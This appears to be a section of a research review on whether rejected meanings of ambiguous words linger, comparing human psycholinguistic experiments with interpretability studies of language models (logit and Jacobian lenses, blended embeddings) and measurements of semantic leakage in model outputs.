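All three versions understood the sentence correctly, but the card meaning interfered with the decision for longer in versions with less knowledge. The simulation shows only that knowledge could produce the difference. McNamara assumed that skilled readers activate more knowledge and did not try to reproduce the actual reaction times.

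*Suppressing irrelevant information* reports a test of the idea on people. In two experiments, participants who knew a lot about baseball got rid of the irrelevant meaning of an ambiguous word faster, regardless of their reading skill, but only when the sentence was about baseball. In a third, general knowledge gave the same advantage in sentences on general topics. These results are a problem for Gernsbacher's idea of a general suppression skill, which should help with every topic. Suppression could still be one of several processes involved, because readers who know more about a topic also have a richer context that could produce suppressing signals.

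Gernsbacher's group raised a further complication themselves in *Reading Skill and Suppression Revisited*, which reports that skilled readers were faster to accept a meaning that the sentence had not implied. If less skilled readers keep unwanted meanings active, they might be expected to have the advantage here, as they might with puns, which require the unwanted meaning. The suppression account can explain the result if skilled readers quickly suppress the fitting meaning when the task calls for the other one. But the account then predicts both fast rejection and fast acceptance of an unwanted meaning, and it becomes difficult to think of a result that would count against it.

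Decay at a fixed rate is the least plausible of the three accounts. It doesn't explain why the speed at which a rejected meaning fades depends on knowledge of the topic, or how the meaning could fall below its baseline. It is much less clear whether people have a dedicated process for suppressing rejected meanings. The below-baseline results are the best evidence for one, but they may depend on the task.

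### Sentences that people only half correct

Experiments with single words mostly measure delays of a second or less, but with whole sentences, researchers can ask people afterwards what they think happened. In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) gave students sentences such as "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods" and then asked, "Did Bill hunt the deer?" Because "ran" needs "the deer" as its subject, a reader who first thinks Bill hunted the deer and then fully corrects that mistake should answer no.

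Readers often confidently answered yes. They understood that the deer ran into the woods but still believed that Bill had hunted it, although no single grammatical analysis of the sentence allows both.

A "yes" could also be a sensible guess. If a man is hunting and there is a deer about, perhaps he is hunting the deer. Christianson and colleagues therefore needed to find out how much the misleading grammar added to this guess. In their first two experiments, each with 36 students and 42 sets of sentences, they varied three things:

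- **An alternative object.** In "While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods", the deer can't be the object of "hunted".
- **The length of the misleading part.** "The deer" became "the deer that was brown and graceful", which gives the wrong analysis more time to settle.
- **Plausibility.** In some versions the deer "paced in the zoo", where Bill is unlikely to be hunting it.

One group read the sentences one word at a time as the words flashed up. The other read whole sentences at its own pace, to check whether the first group had made mistakes because it forgot how the sentences began. Both the length of the misleading part and the plausibility of the story affected how often readers fully corrected their mistake. The effect of length is hard to explain as guessing, because calling a deer brown and graceful lengthens the sentence without making the deer more likely to be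 hunted.

The pheasant sentences are an imperfect control because they both prevent the misreading and tell the reader what Bill was hunting, which makes it less reasonable to guess that he hunted the deer. Later experiments in the series avoided this problem by adding a comma or reversing the order of the clauses, and these changes also affected the misreading. Other experiments used verbs such as "dressed". "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed" means that Anna dressed herself, so the sentence doesn't leave open whom she dressed. Readers still often concluded that she had dressed the baby.

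### Good enough, or two structures at once?

Christianson and colleagues attribute the errors to what they call good-enough processing, in which people repair a sentence only until it seems to make sense. Once readers have made the deer the subject of "ran", they don't have to go back and discard the idea that it was being hunted.

The account covers more than garden-path sentences. *Good enough processing*, a review of two decades of such research, also discusses "The dog was bitten by the man", which people often take to mean that the dog bit the man. The grammar never suggests that reading, so the error may just come from knowing what dogs and men usually do. Wrong answers about garden-path sentences could arise the same way, so they are not necessarily left over from an abandoned analysis.

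If good-enough processing leaves the repair of a misreading unfinished, readers may never build the correct structure, or they may build it without clearing away the old one. In *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*, Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) used eye movements to tell these possibilities apart. Their first experiment used words such as "himself", which must match the subject in gender. Readers noticed a mismatch even after a garden path, which they could do only if they had made the right noun the subject. In a second experiment, the misreading of one sentence interfered with reading the next. Slattery and colleagues concluded that people build the correct structure, but traces of the earlier one remain and compete with it.

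A rejected reading steers behaviour only if the reader has built the correct structure and the old one still has an effect. A reader who never recovers from "Bill hunted the deer" has not rejected that reading, and says yes to the question because they still believe it.

Asking readers "Did Bill hunt the deer?" has the same drawback as showing people ACE, because the question presents the misreading again and may revive it.

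### Effects on the next sentence

Van Gompel, Pickering and colleagues (2006), in *The activation of inappropriate analyses in garden-path sentences*, avoided that problem by never asking about the misreading. They used structural priming, the tendency to reuse a grammatical structure one has just encountered. Participants read sentences like "While the man was visiting the children played outside", but with a longer description of the children. At first, "the children" looks like the object of "visiting", which would make the verb transitive, but the rest of the sentence rules this out. Participants then completed the beginning of an unrelated sentence.

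Other participants or trials had the same sentence with a comma after "visiting", which prevented the misreading. Both versions have the same words and the same final meaning. If people completely discard the reading in which "visiting" takes an object, it shouldn't matter which version they read.

Participants produced more transitive sentences after the garden-path version than after the version with a comma. So the abandoned structure affected what people wrote next, although nothing in the new sentence required a transitive structure.

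However, some of the difference between the two versions could come from the comma reducing transitive completions. The comma makes it clear from the start that "visiting" has no object, so it may strengthen the priming from the correct, intransitive structure. A neutral sentence that primes neither structure would help separate this effect from any increase in transitive completions after the garden path.

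Van Gompel and colleagues do not settle on a mechanism. The transitive analysis may have left a trace in memory, or some readers may not have fully corrected the sentence. In the second case, part of the effect would again come from people who never rejected the misreading. The effect is still better evidence than the answers about Bill and the deer, because a misreading can influence people's next sentence even if they don't believe it.

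The influence was on grammar rather than content. Participants became slightly more likely to give some other verb an object, but they didn't go on to write about a man visiting children. In the crane request, a similar trace might affect the style or form of the names without any of them mentioning a heron.

### The lasting effect of the selected meaning

Rodd and colleagues (2013), in *Long-term priming of the meanings of ambiguous words*, found that a single encounter with an ambiguous word in its less common meaning made people more likely to think of that meaning about 20 minutes later. This effect, called word-meaning priming, strengthened the meaning people had selected the first time, though it is easily mistaken for an effect of a rejected meaning.

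Selecting one meaning can also make the other harder to use. *The activation—selection model of meaning* (Gorfein, Brown and DeBiasi, 2007) describes an experiment by Simpson and Kellas in which "bank" first came before "river". When it later came before "money", people were slow to read "money" aloud, even after 12 other trials. In other experiments the effect was short-lived. After judging that "She won the match" made sense, people were slower and less accurate with "She blew out the match", but four sentences in between removed the difference.

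Gorfein and colleagues propose that these effects, which look like suppression of the rejected meaning, arise because selecting a meaning strengthens it. Suppose the money meaning of "bank" has a strength of 8 and the river meaning a strength of 2, and people choose each in proportion to its strength. They will think of money 80% of the time. If reading about a river raises the river meaning to 3, the share for money drops to $8/(8+3)$, or about 73%, even though the money meaning still has a strength of 8.

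In one set of experiments, people first met a word in its less common meaning and then in its dominant one. They chose the dominant meaning more often at that point. But when the word came up later without helpful context, they chose the dominant meaning less often than usual, so the first selection still had an effect after a second one in the opposite direction.

If the harbour machine gets a bird-like name, the cause could also be an earlier discussion of cranes in a wetland, where the bird was the selected reading. To rule this out, an experiment on rejected readings would have to start each request in a new conversation.

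### Brief activation and later behaviour

Van Gompel and colleagues provide the most direct human evidence that a rejected reading can change what someone does next, because their participants wrote new sentences rather than answering questions about the old one. Slattery and colleagues' second experiment supports this, since remnants of one sentence affected how people read another. Johnson and Anderson's "yogurt" result also concerns later behaviour, but there the rejected meaning had less influence after several rounds of practice with the competing meaning.

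The priming for SPY and the slow responses to ACE show that an unwanted meaning was active when the test word appeared. It could also have had a later effect, but these results don't demonstrate one. Christianson and colleagues did find wrong beliefs that persisted after people had read the sentence, though some of their readers may never have rejected the misreading.

None of these people were carrying out an instruction. Someone who takes "name a crane" to mean the machine has a reason to keep birds out of the answer, and the results of Nievas and Marí-Beffa suggest that people suppress an unwanted meaning mostly when accuracy matters. The effect that van Gompel and colleagues found could therefore be weaker for instructions, or even reversed.

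## How does a language model settle on one meaning?

Researchers can read every number in a language model's states, so they can study what happens to the bird meaning of "crane" without measuring reaction times, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean. One approach is to compare the states a model computes for the same word in two different sentences, as Scott, Pat and Liesaputra did in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026).

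They used three open models, from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion. Each model processed between 156 and 167 pairs of sentences containing words with unrelated meanings, such as "bank", and about 90 pairs with words whose meaning has expanded, such as "mouse". The researchers measured the cosine distance between the two states for each word. It depends only on the angle between the vectors, and is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. For the words with unrelated meanings, the typical distances were:

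| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

In all three models, the states were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together again. Scott and colleagues mention that Ma and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in Llama and Qwen models, and that the best layer for separating meanings varied between model families.

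Scott and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a state from any layer into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. By contrast, these predictions differed more and more between the two sentences, and most in the last layers. Scott and colleagues conclude that late states still distinguish the two meanings, but in a form that barely affects cosine distance.

### Which states did they compare?

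Scott and colleagues include "crane" in their list of words, with the sentences "The crane waded through the shallow water" and "The crane lifted the steel beam". They write that they read the states at the position of the ambiguous word. But both sentences begin with "The crane", so under the causal rule the distance between the states at "crane" must be exactly zero in every layer. The same is true at "pen" in "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs".

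Both pairs still passed a check that required the model's next-token predictions to differ between the two sentences. The researchers must have taken the predictions from a later position for that check, at least, but they don't explain this. Most of their pairs already differ before the ambiguous word, so a few zeros would hardly change the averages. The uncertainty about position matters more for the predictions. If these came from the ends of the sentences, they would differ partly because the sentences end in different words. A model would continue differently after "pigs" than after "writing", however it interpreted "pen".

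The growing difference in predictions may also reflect the model's growing confidence. Suppose the next word can only be one of two, and the model favours a different one after each sentence. If it gives the favoured word a probability of 60% each time, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the measure Scott and colleagues used, is 0.08. At 99%, it is 4.5. Predictions in the last layers were sometimes so close to certain that the measure became infinite. The divergence could therefore keep rising even if the model had already separated the two meanings in the middle layers.

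Scott and colleagues also used activation patching, with sentence pairs that do differ before the ambiguous word, such as "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". They replaced the state at "bank" in one sentence with the state from the other, then checked how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the other sentence. For words with unrelated meanings, about a quarter to a third matched after patching in the early layers, 66% to 79% in the middle layers, and at least 95% in the late layers.

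The middle-layer result is more informative than the late-layer one. If the predictions were for the word right after "bank", the model computed them from the last state at "bank", so a patch near the end replaces almost everything that determines them. After a middle-layer patch, many layers still process the new state. But the replaced state also contains information about "steep" or "local", so the patch may transfer more than the meaning of "bank".

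### Why distance doesn't reveal a rejected meaning

Even a perfect measurement of distance wouldn't tell us whether the bird was still active in a sentence about a machine. Suppose a state at "crane" consists of three parts at right angles to each other: a bird part $b$, a machine part $m$ and a part $c$ that both sentences share. The selected meaning has strength 1, the rejected meaning has strength $q$, and the shared part has strength $k$:

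$$h_{\text{bird}} = k\,c + b + q\,m, \qquad h_{\text{machine}} = k\,c + q\,b + m$$

The cosine distance between the two states is then

$$d = \frac{(1-q)^2}{k^2 + 1 + q^2}$$

With $k = 1$ and no trace of the rejected meaning, the distance is 0.5. It drops to 0.2 if the shared part doubles in strength, perhaps because both states now encode that a verb is likely to come next. It also drops to 0.2 if the shared part stays the same and the rejected meaning rises to about 35% of the selected one's strength. So when states move closer together in the late layers, the rejected meaning may be coming back, or it may be completely absent.

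Telling these possibilities apart requires either a comparison with an unambiguous word, such as "hoist", or a way to look for the bird meaning in a single state.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It lists the words that a single state makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text, so researchers can use it to look for a meaning in that state. The team applied it mostly to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

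The method starts by asking what would happen if one number in a state were slightly larger. The change would pass through the remaining layers and alter the final states at the same position and at later ones. A table of all these effects is called a Jacobian matrix. In any single text, it would partly reflect what that text happens to be about, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over many positions in 1,000 texts:

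$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, $t'$ is the same or a later position, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. Each layer has one such matrix. To read a state, the researchers compute

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

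The matrix $J_\ell$ translates the state into the format of the final layer. As in the model's usual last step, "norm" then rescales the result, $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving out $J_\ell$ gives the logit lens, which works reasonably well in late layers but produces mostly noise in earlier ones.

Each token in the vocabulary therefore corresponds to a direction in each layer, and the lens measures how strongly a state points in that direction. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" part of the states with an "ant" part, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, and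 Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer matching the new concept 70% of the time. So the model often uses what the lens lists, which a probe alone could not have shown.

The researchers number the layers from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model. Before about layer 38, the lens shows little that makes sense. From there to about layer 92, it tends to list abstract concepts related to the text, and in the last few layers it mostly lists the next token.

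### Half of one country and half of another

To find out when a model commits to one interpretation, Gurnee and colleagues gave it a word that was partly one country and partly another. A model begins with a fixed vector for each token, called its embedding. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings:

$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

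They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and raised the weight $\alpha$ from 0 (entirely country B) to 1 (entirely country A). At every layer, they measured how far the state had moved along the line from the state for B to the state for A:

$$s = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_B)\cdot(h_A - h_B)}{\lVert h_A - h_B\rVert^2}$$

This share is 0 when the state is identical to country B's and 1 when it is identical to country A's. It does not depend on the J-lens, so flaws in the lens can't affect it.

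In the early layers, the share roughly matched the mixture. If the word was 30% France and 70% China, the state was about the same. From about layer 38, the state was close to one country or the other, and it switched abruptly when the mixture passed a threshold.

An appendix to the study reports how sharp the switch was, measured as the change in $\alpha$ needed to move the share from 10% to 90%. This value would be 0.8 for a state that exactly followed the mixture and 0 for a perfect switch. It fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42, so the commitment took about a fifth of the model's depth. The transition was somewhat sharper, and finished earlier, in the part of the state that lies along J-lens directions than in the rest.

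An average share of 0.5 could mean that every state is half and half, or that half of the states represent one country and half the other. To find out which, the researchers took the mixture for each pair that was most evenly balanced on average and looked at the individual sentences. In early layers, most shares were near 0.5. About halfway through the model, the share in the J-lens part was usually close to 0 or 1, while the share in the rest of the state was still often in between. A little later, the shares for both parts had separated into two groups.

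This is evidence that the rejected meaning doesn't linger. After the switch, the state for a blended word looks much like the state for a word that named only one country. But a share close to 0 doesn't rule out a small remainder, and the share measures only one line through a space with thousands of dimensions.

Later words can also use the mixed states from the early layers. For example, the next word's state at layer 11 can use the blended word's state at layer 10, where the meanings are still mixed. The experiment recorded states only at the blended word, so it can't show whether the mixed states affect anything that follows.

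### Ignition

Gurnee and colleagues ran this experiment because of global workspace theory, which holds that most processing in the brain is unconscious and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many other processes can draw on. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) discuss the comparison with language models in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The neuronal version of the theory, which Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop, predicts that information enters the workspace through "ignition", a sudden amplification of brain activity about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus. If the stimulus is just at the threshold of awareness, ignition happens only some of the time.

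In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache wrote that Gurnee and colleagues had not fully demonstrated ignition in the model, and proposed an experiment with stimuli of gradually increasing strength. They later added a note about the blended words, writing that the early layers represent the ambiguity and the J-lens part then quickly changes to an all-or-none representation of one possibility. But Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether competition in the model resembles ignition in the brain.

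A brain can respond differently to the same stimulus on different occasions, but a transformer given the same input computes essentially the same states. The two groups of responses to evenly blended words must therefore come from differences between the sentences and country pairs. Apparently, even a sentence that seems neutral can tip a model towards one interpretation. An experimenter who tried only one wording of the crane request might find a strong bird effect, or none, because of an unimportant detail of that wording.

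### Is a blended word like an ambiguous one?

The word "crane" and a blend of two country embeddings both give a model two incompatible interpretations at one position in the text. In both cases, the model needs several layers to reach a more definite interpretation. But "crane" has a single embedding, which appeared many times in training. A mixture of France and China lies between two familiar embeddings, and the model has probably never processed anything like it.

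The sharp switch might therefore come from the network correcting for a strange input. Gurnee and colleagues mention a study by Janiak and colleagues, who also moved gradually from one input to another. The middle layers stayed almost the same over a stretch, then changed abruptly. If networks generally pull unfamiliar inputs towards the nearest familiar one, the experiment may reveal little about how they choose between the meanings of a real word.

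Training may even encourage a model to keep both meanings of a real word open, though it has never rewarded a model for keeping half of France open. After "Our new crane", the best prediction of the next word takes both the bird and the machine into account, each weighted by its probability. A model that committed to the bird would make very poor predictions whenever the text turned out to be about construction.

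The blended-country sentences also contained no context that clearly favoured one country, but the model still committed to one meaning, as listeners seem to have done after hearing "John removed the organ". Such firm commitment makes a lingering alternative less likely when the clarification comes before the ambiguous word. In the crane request, the clarification comes afterwards, so a model that commits as firmly at "crane" might commit to the bird, which could leave a complete bird reading at that word.

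None of this transfers easily to "Delete the drafts and notes from March", where the ambiguity is in how the words are grouped. A grouping has no embedding, so researchers can't blend two groupings in this way.

### Can two options stay active together?

Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues uses a prompt that looks more like an instruction. The prompt contains a history of choices between A and B, ending with A, and a statement that the most recent outcome made the model either happy or sad. It then instructs the model to consider whether to repeat or switch its previous choice and to answer with a single character.

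At the prompt's final full stop, the J-lens listed words such as "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version, and "switch" and "change" in the sad version. The prompt names both strategies, but only the one that fits the outcome was strong in the lens. When the researchers swapped the two strategies in the model's states, its answer changed from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one, so the model was using the strategy that was strong in the lens.

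If rejected options generally stayed active in a model, "switch" should have been prominent in the happy version too, since the word was in the prompt. This is some of the best evidence against a lingering alternative, but it comes from one pair of prompts, and an option can be present but too weak to stand out in the lens. The lens reading also came from the final full stop, and earlier positions may have kept the other strategy. The instruction was also not ambiguous, because it explicitly offered a choice between two actions, whereas someone asking for crane names would not mention the bird as an option.

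Other results show that a model has room for more than one concept at once. Gurnee and colleagues told a model to concentrate on both citrus fruits and farm animals while it copied out an unrelated sentence. When one topic was among the top ten words in the lens, the other was too 46% of the time. The figure would have been about 53% if the topics had no effect on each other, so they hardly competed. But when one of the two tasks was a sum, the concept and the answer appeared together only 9% of the time, compared with an expected 29%. Since two topics can appear together, lack of space is probably not the reason if the machine meaning pushes out the bird meaning.

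But new information can quickly displace old information. In another experiment, a model read a list of words from one category, then words from another. After eight animals and one colour, colours dominated the lens and most of the animals had disappeared. When the list stayed with animals, they remained throughout the 20-word block. The change of category mattered much more than the number of words that had passed, so the effect resembles competition more than decay. Reading "harbour machinery" after "crane" might remove bird-related concepts in the same way, at least from the states at later words.

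### What the lens can miss

The J-lens directions account for at most 10% of the variation in each state, but they are unusually important for what a model can report. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something from a category and then name it, and tried to switch its choice to another item by altering its states. Changing the J-lens part of a concept moved the new item into the model's top five answers 59% of the time. Changing the rest of the concept did so 5% of the time, although the rest accounted for about 93% of the variation.

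A rejected meaning could still have an effect without appearing in the lens, because some routine processing hardly depends on the J-lens directions. For example, a model could still continue a Spanish passage in Spanish after the researchers had replaced "Spanish" with "French" in those directions. The lens might also not show an influence like the one van Gompel and colleagues found in people, a slight preference for one grammatical structure.

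Gurnee and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's states into many separate features. At most about 15% of the features lined up closely with a few J-lens directions and did more than predict the next token. The features furthest from the J-lens directions seemed mostly to track syntax and similar details, such as whether a number was the first digit of a page range. This suggests that the lens picks out many of the meaningful concepts, but the features only approximate what a model represents.

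The J-lens is also limited because it has one direction for each token, so it can't directly list a concept whose name takes several tokens. If "Longshanks" takes three tokens, the lens could show only a fragment of the name even when the model is about to suggest it. An experimenter would have to look for related words such as "bird" or "wings", which might not cover the same idea.

In a review from the same collection of commentaries, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes the lens as a rough approximation of a model's working memory. He expects it to miss some concepts and list others that aren't there. These errors are likely to matter more when researchers use the lens to change states, because an edit may remove only part of a concept and disturb something else. Nanda recommends the lens more for coming up with hypotheses than for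 confirming them. So if "bird" appeared in the lens after the crane request, researchers would still have to show that it affected the names.

Nanda still found some of the experiments convincing, including the one on repeating or switching. There is no obvious reason for a full stop to carry the chosen strategy unless the model has worked it out and will use it. Nanda's group also reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model.

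Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". The researchers also found that these tokens appeared in the lens after sentences whose type or context was unclear, including crossword clues, wordplay and lines that could be prose or poetry. Adding clarifying text made the tokens less common. When the researchers weakened the directions for these tokens, the model became worse at identifying the type of text. These results are preliminary, and weakening any direction can damage a model in unintended ways. But they raise the possibility that models have a general process for handling unclear text, in addition to whatever happens to the individual meanings.

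### Layers and milliseconds

In the blended-word experiment, both possibilities are present at first and one soon dominates, which resembles what research on people has found. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a model's depth could play a similar role to time, because its layers carry out steps one after another.

There is good evidence that a model's layers at a single word can stand in for the stages of processing that word before the next one arrives. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens's top result was 21 at first, then 42 about eight layers later, and finally 49. Later layers used the results of earlier ones, much as a person would do the sum in stages.

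The comparison fails once more text arrives. A few syllables after "bugs", a listener has both processed the word further and heard more of the sentence. In a transformer, these are separate: deeper layers add processing but no new words, while each later word adds text but starts again from the first layer. Gurnee and colleagues therefore describe a transformer as having two dimensions of time. A test like Swinney's delayed one would have to look at the words after "crane", because even the deepest state at "crane" cannot reflect the later mention of the harbour.

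A transformer also can't spend longer on a difficult word, because it puts every token through the same number of layers. Readers, by contrast, looked longer at "suit" when the sentence supported its less common meaning. If a model needs more steps, it has to continue working at later positions or write out some of its reasoning. Reading time therefore has no direct counterpart in a model, and layer 38 can't be converted into milliseconds. Even comparisons between models are uncertain, since Scott and colleagues found that switching off a single layer had very different effects in the three models they studied.

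Memory may be the most important difference between a human listener and a transformer. A listener's brain activity begins to fade within moments, so a rejected meaning can affect later behavior only if it stays active, leaves some trace or comes back to mind. A transformer still has its states at "crane" when it writes the tenth name, even if the bird meaning has disappeared from every later state.

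## Do unintended word meanings leak into what models write?

If the bird meaning of "crane" remains in a model's states and has any effect, bird-related words should appear in its answers slightly more often than they otherwise would. The closest published measurements come from research on semantic leakage. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) introduced this term for the undue influence of words in a prompt on the text a model writes. Given the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o answered "school bus driver". For a man who likes koalas, it gave eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food.

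### Measuring a leak

Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 test prompts, each mentioning a concept that should not affect the answer. They paired each one with a control prompt that omits the concept. For example, the control for a prompt that mentions koalas is "His favorite food is". A pair counts as a leak if the answer to the test prompt is closer in meaning to the concept than the answer to the control prompt is.

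One test prompt uses an idiom: a woman gives a man "the green light for the new project", and a day later he mails invitations in an envelope whose colour the model has to supply. GPT-3.5 answered "bright green to match the theme of the project". The concept being tested is "green". Suppose the control prompt produces "white", and an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, gives a similarity of 0.7 between "green" and the first answer and 0.5 between "green" and "white". The pair scores 1 because the first similarity is higher. It would score 0 if the second were higher and 0.5 if they were equal, which rarely happens unless the model gives the same answer to both prompts.

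The Leak-Rate $L$ is the average score over all pairs. If $p_t$ is the share of pairs in which the test answer is closer to the concept, and $p_c$ is the share in which the control answer is closer, then

$$L = p_t + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - p_t - p_c) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_t - p_c)$$

Without leakage, $L$ should be about 50%. A rate of 75% means that $p_t$ exceeds $p_c$ by 50 percentage points, not that three quarters of the answers contain a leak. The rate also doesn't measure how strong a leak is, since similarities of 0.51 and 0.50 count as much as the green envelope.

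### Rates in 13 models

Gonen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. They measured similarity in three ways, and every model scored above 50% on all three, with scores ranging from 61.2% to 85.5%. Much of that range comes from the choice of measure. The same GPT-4 answers scored 61.2% on one measure and 84.4% on another.

Two native English speakers who did not know the experiment's purpose also judged one pair of answers per prompt from two of the models. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, they noticed the effect too, but somewhat less of it, with a rate of 66.7% compared with 71% to 77% for the automatic measures. By the formula above, the number of pairs in which they judged the test answer closer to the concept exceeded the number in which they judged the control answer closer by 33 in every 100.

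Instruction tuning seems to increase leakage. These are the rates for the Llama models on BERTScore, one of the three measures:

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8% | 72.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6% | 76.3% |

The difference was statistically significant for every model except Llama 2 13B. Gonen and colleagues suspect that the tuning rewards less generic answers, and "school bus driver" is more specific than "teacher".

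They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. The Llama models generally leaked more at lower temperatures, and most at zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. The GPT models showed no clear trend. Random sampling alone therefore doesn't explain the leaks in Llama.

### When context rules out the ordinary meaning

In "He likes yellow", the word "yellow" has its ordinary meaning. A model that then mentions a school bus has understood the word correctly and let it influence an unrelated answer. It has not rejected any reading, so most of the 109 prompts provide little evidence about whether the bird meaning of "crane" affects the response to the crane request.

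The green light is a better comparison. In that sentence the phrase means permission, though the words could also refer to a colour. In another of these prompts, a woman gets "cold feet" before speaking and stays at home the next day because she has hurt some part of her body. GPT-4o chose her ankle. But ankle injuries are common, and a model might well give the same answer if the prompt said she was nervous. Without that comparison, one such answer doesn't show that the literal meaning of "cold feet" affected the model's choice.

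Some names also have an ordinary meaning that doesn't apply to the person. A Llama model gave a man called Cedar a friend who lives in a treehouse, and GPT-4o set its story about a child named Coral in a seaside town, with crabs, dolphins and a basket for shells. But names are weaker evidence than idioms, because authors often choose names that suit a story, and the models may have learned that habit.

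Gonen and colleagues don't give a separate rate for idioms or names. Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, does so for colours, using four small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Some prompts mention a colour in its ordinary sense. Others contain a name such as Ruby or Greenwich, or a set expression such as "to tell a white lie". The averages for the four models were:

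| The prompt contains | The model has to name | BERTScore | SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colour | Something other than a colour | 74.3% | 71.9% |
| A colour | A colour | 67.4% | 66.9% |
| A name or set expression | A colour | 64.0% | 67.2% |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison, because the model has to name a colour in both. Ruling out the ordinary meaning hardly lowered the rate. One of the four models tended to repeat the colour from the prompt, which inflates the middle row. Without that model, the averages would be about 62% and 60% for ordinary colours, and 66% on both measures for names and expressions.

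This evidence comes closest to measuring the effect of a rejected word meaning, but there is little of it. Smilga reports 60 prompts with names and expressions, but the published rates are consistent with 49 prompts with ten answers each. With so few prompts, the standard error of each model's rate could be as high as 7 percentage points. The sentences also differed between the categories, and Smilga gives no separate figure for set expressions without names.

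The human research suggests that a rejected meaning is most likely to have an effect when it is the dominant one. For idioms, the dominant meaning is probably the figurative one. In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemma-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred the figurative meaning when an idiom appeared without context, and models with a weaker preference were better at recognising literal uses. Testing whether the figurative meaning leaks from a literal use might therefore show a larger effect than the reverse. For example, a story about a real green traffic light could make a model more likely to write about permission.

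*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also provides some evidence from inside the models, using causal tracing, a method closely related to activation patching. It found that early parts of a model retrieve the figurative meaning and suppress the literal one. In later parts, one pathway favours the figurative meaning while a more direct one favours the literal meaning, so both remain available. This would explain how a green envelope could follow from a green light, although an available meaning doesn't necessarily affect later text.

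### Wordplay, guesses and association

Perhaps the green envelope is a joke. Models are trained on many puns, and "He likes ants. His favorite food is" looks like the start of one. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) had to give Gemini 2.5 Flash stricter instructions because it often commented on such prompts instead of completing them, once with "This is a trick question!" The high rates at temperature zero don't rule out wordplay, since a pun may be the most probable continuation of a sentence that seems to set one up.

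Wordplay can't explain every leak. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) reports that a secret a model is supposed to hide can still influence the themes of its writing. Chen and colleagues also measured an effect on pronouns, where there is no joke to make. They gave four base models, which had no instruction tuning, sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and compared the probabilities of "she" and "he" as the next word. Mentioning a store, job or hobby with a gender stereotype shifted the log-odds towards the stereotyped gender by an average of 0.66 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9. The shift was 0.81 nats when the person actually shopped at the store or had the job or hobby. These results don't show that rejected meanings leak, because no meaning is ruled out in the sentences.

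A leak might also be a reasonable guess, since the prompts give a model very little information and liking yellow is at least some information about a person. To test this, Chen and colleagues attached the concept to somebody else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". They used 246 concepts and nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model still scored above 50%, and four leaked more than they did when both sentences were about the same person.

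Chen and colleagues conclude that models are not just building a profile of one person, and the result supports this. But a model could also be predicting the text rather than predicting facts about Michael. Writers tend to stay on a topic, so eucalyptus is more likely than usual in a text that has just mentioned koalas. This explanation works less well for idioms, because a writer who says that someone got cold feet has not made feet the topic.

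That leaves word association. "Green" may make other green things more likely wherever it appears, whatever it means there. The rates from Smilga fit this explanation well, since leakage was about as common when the colour meaning didn't apply as when it did. Through association, the bird could still influence the crane list without the model ever having interpreted the request as being about a bird.

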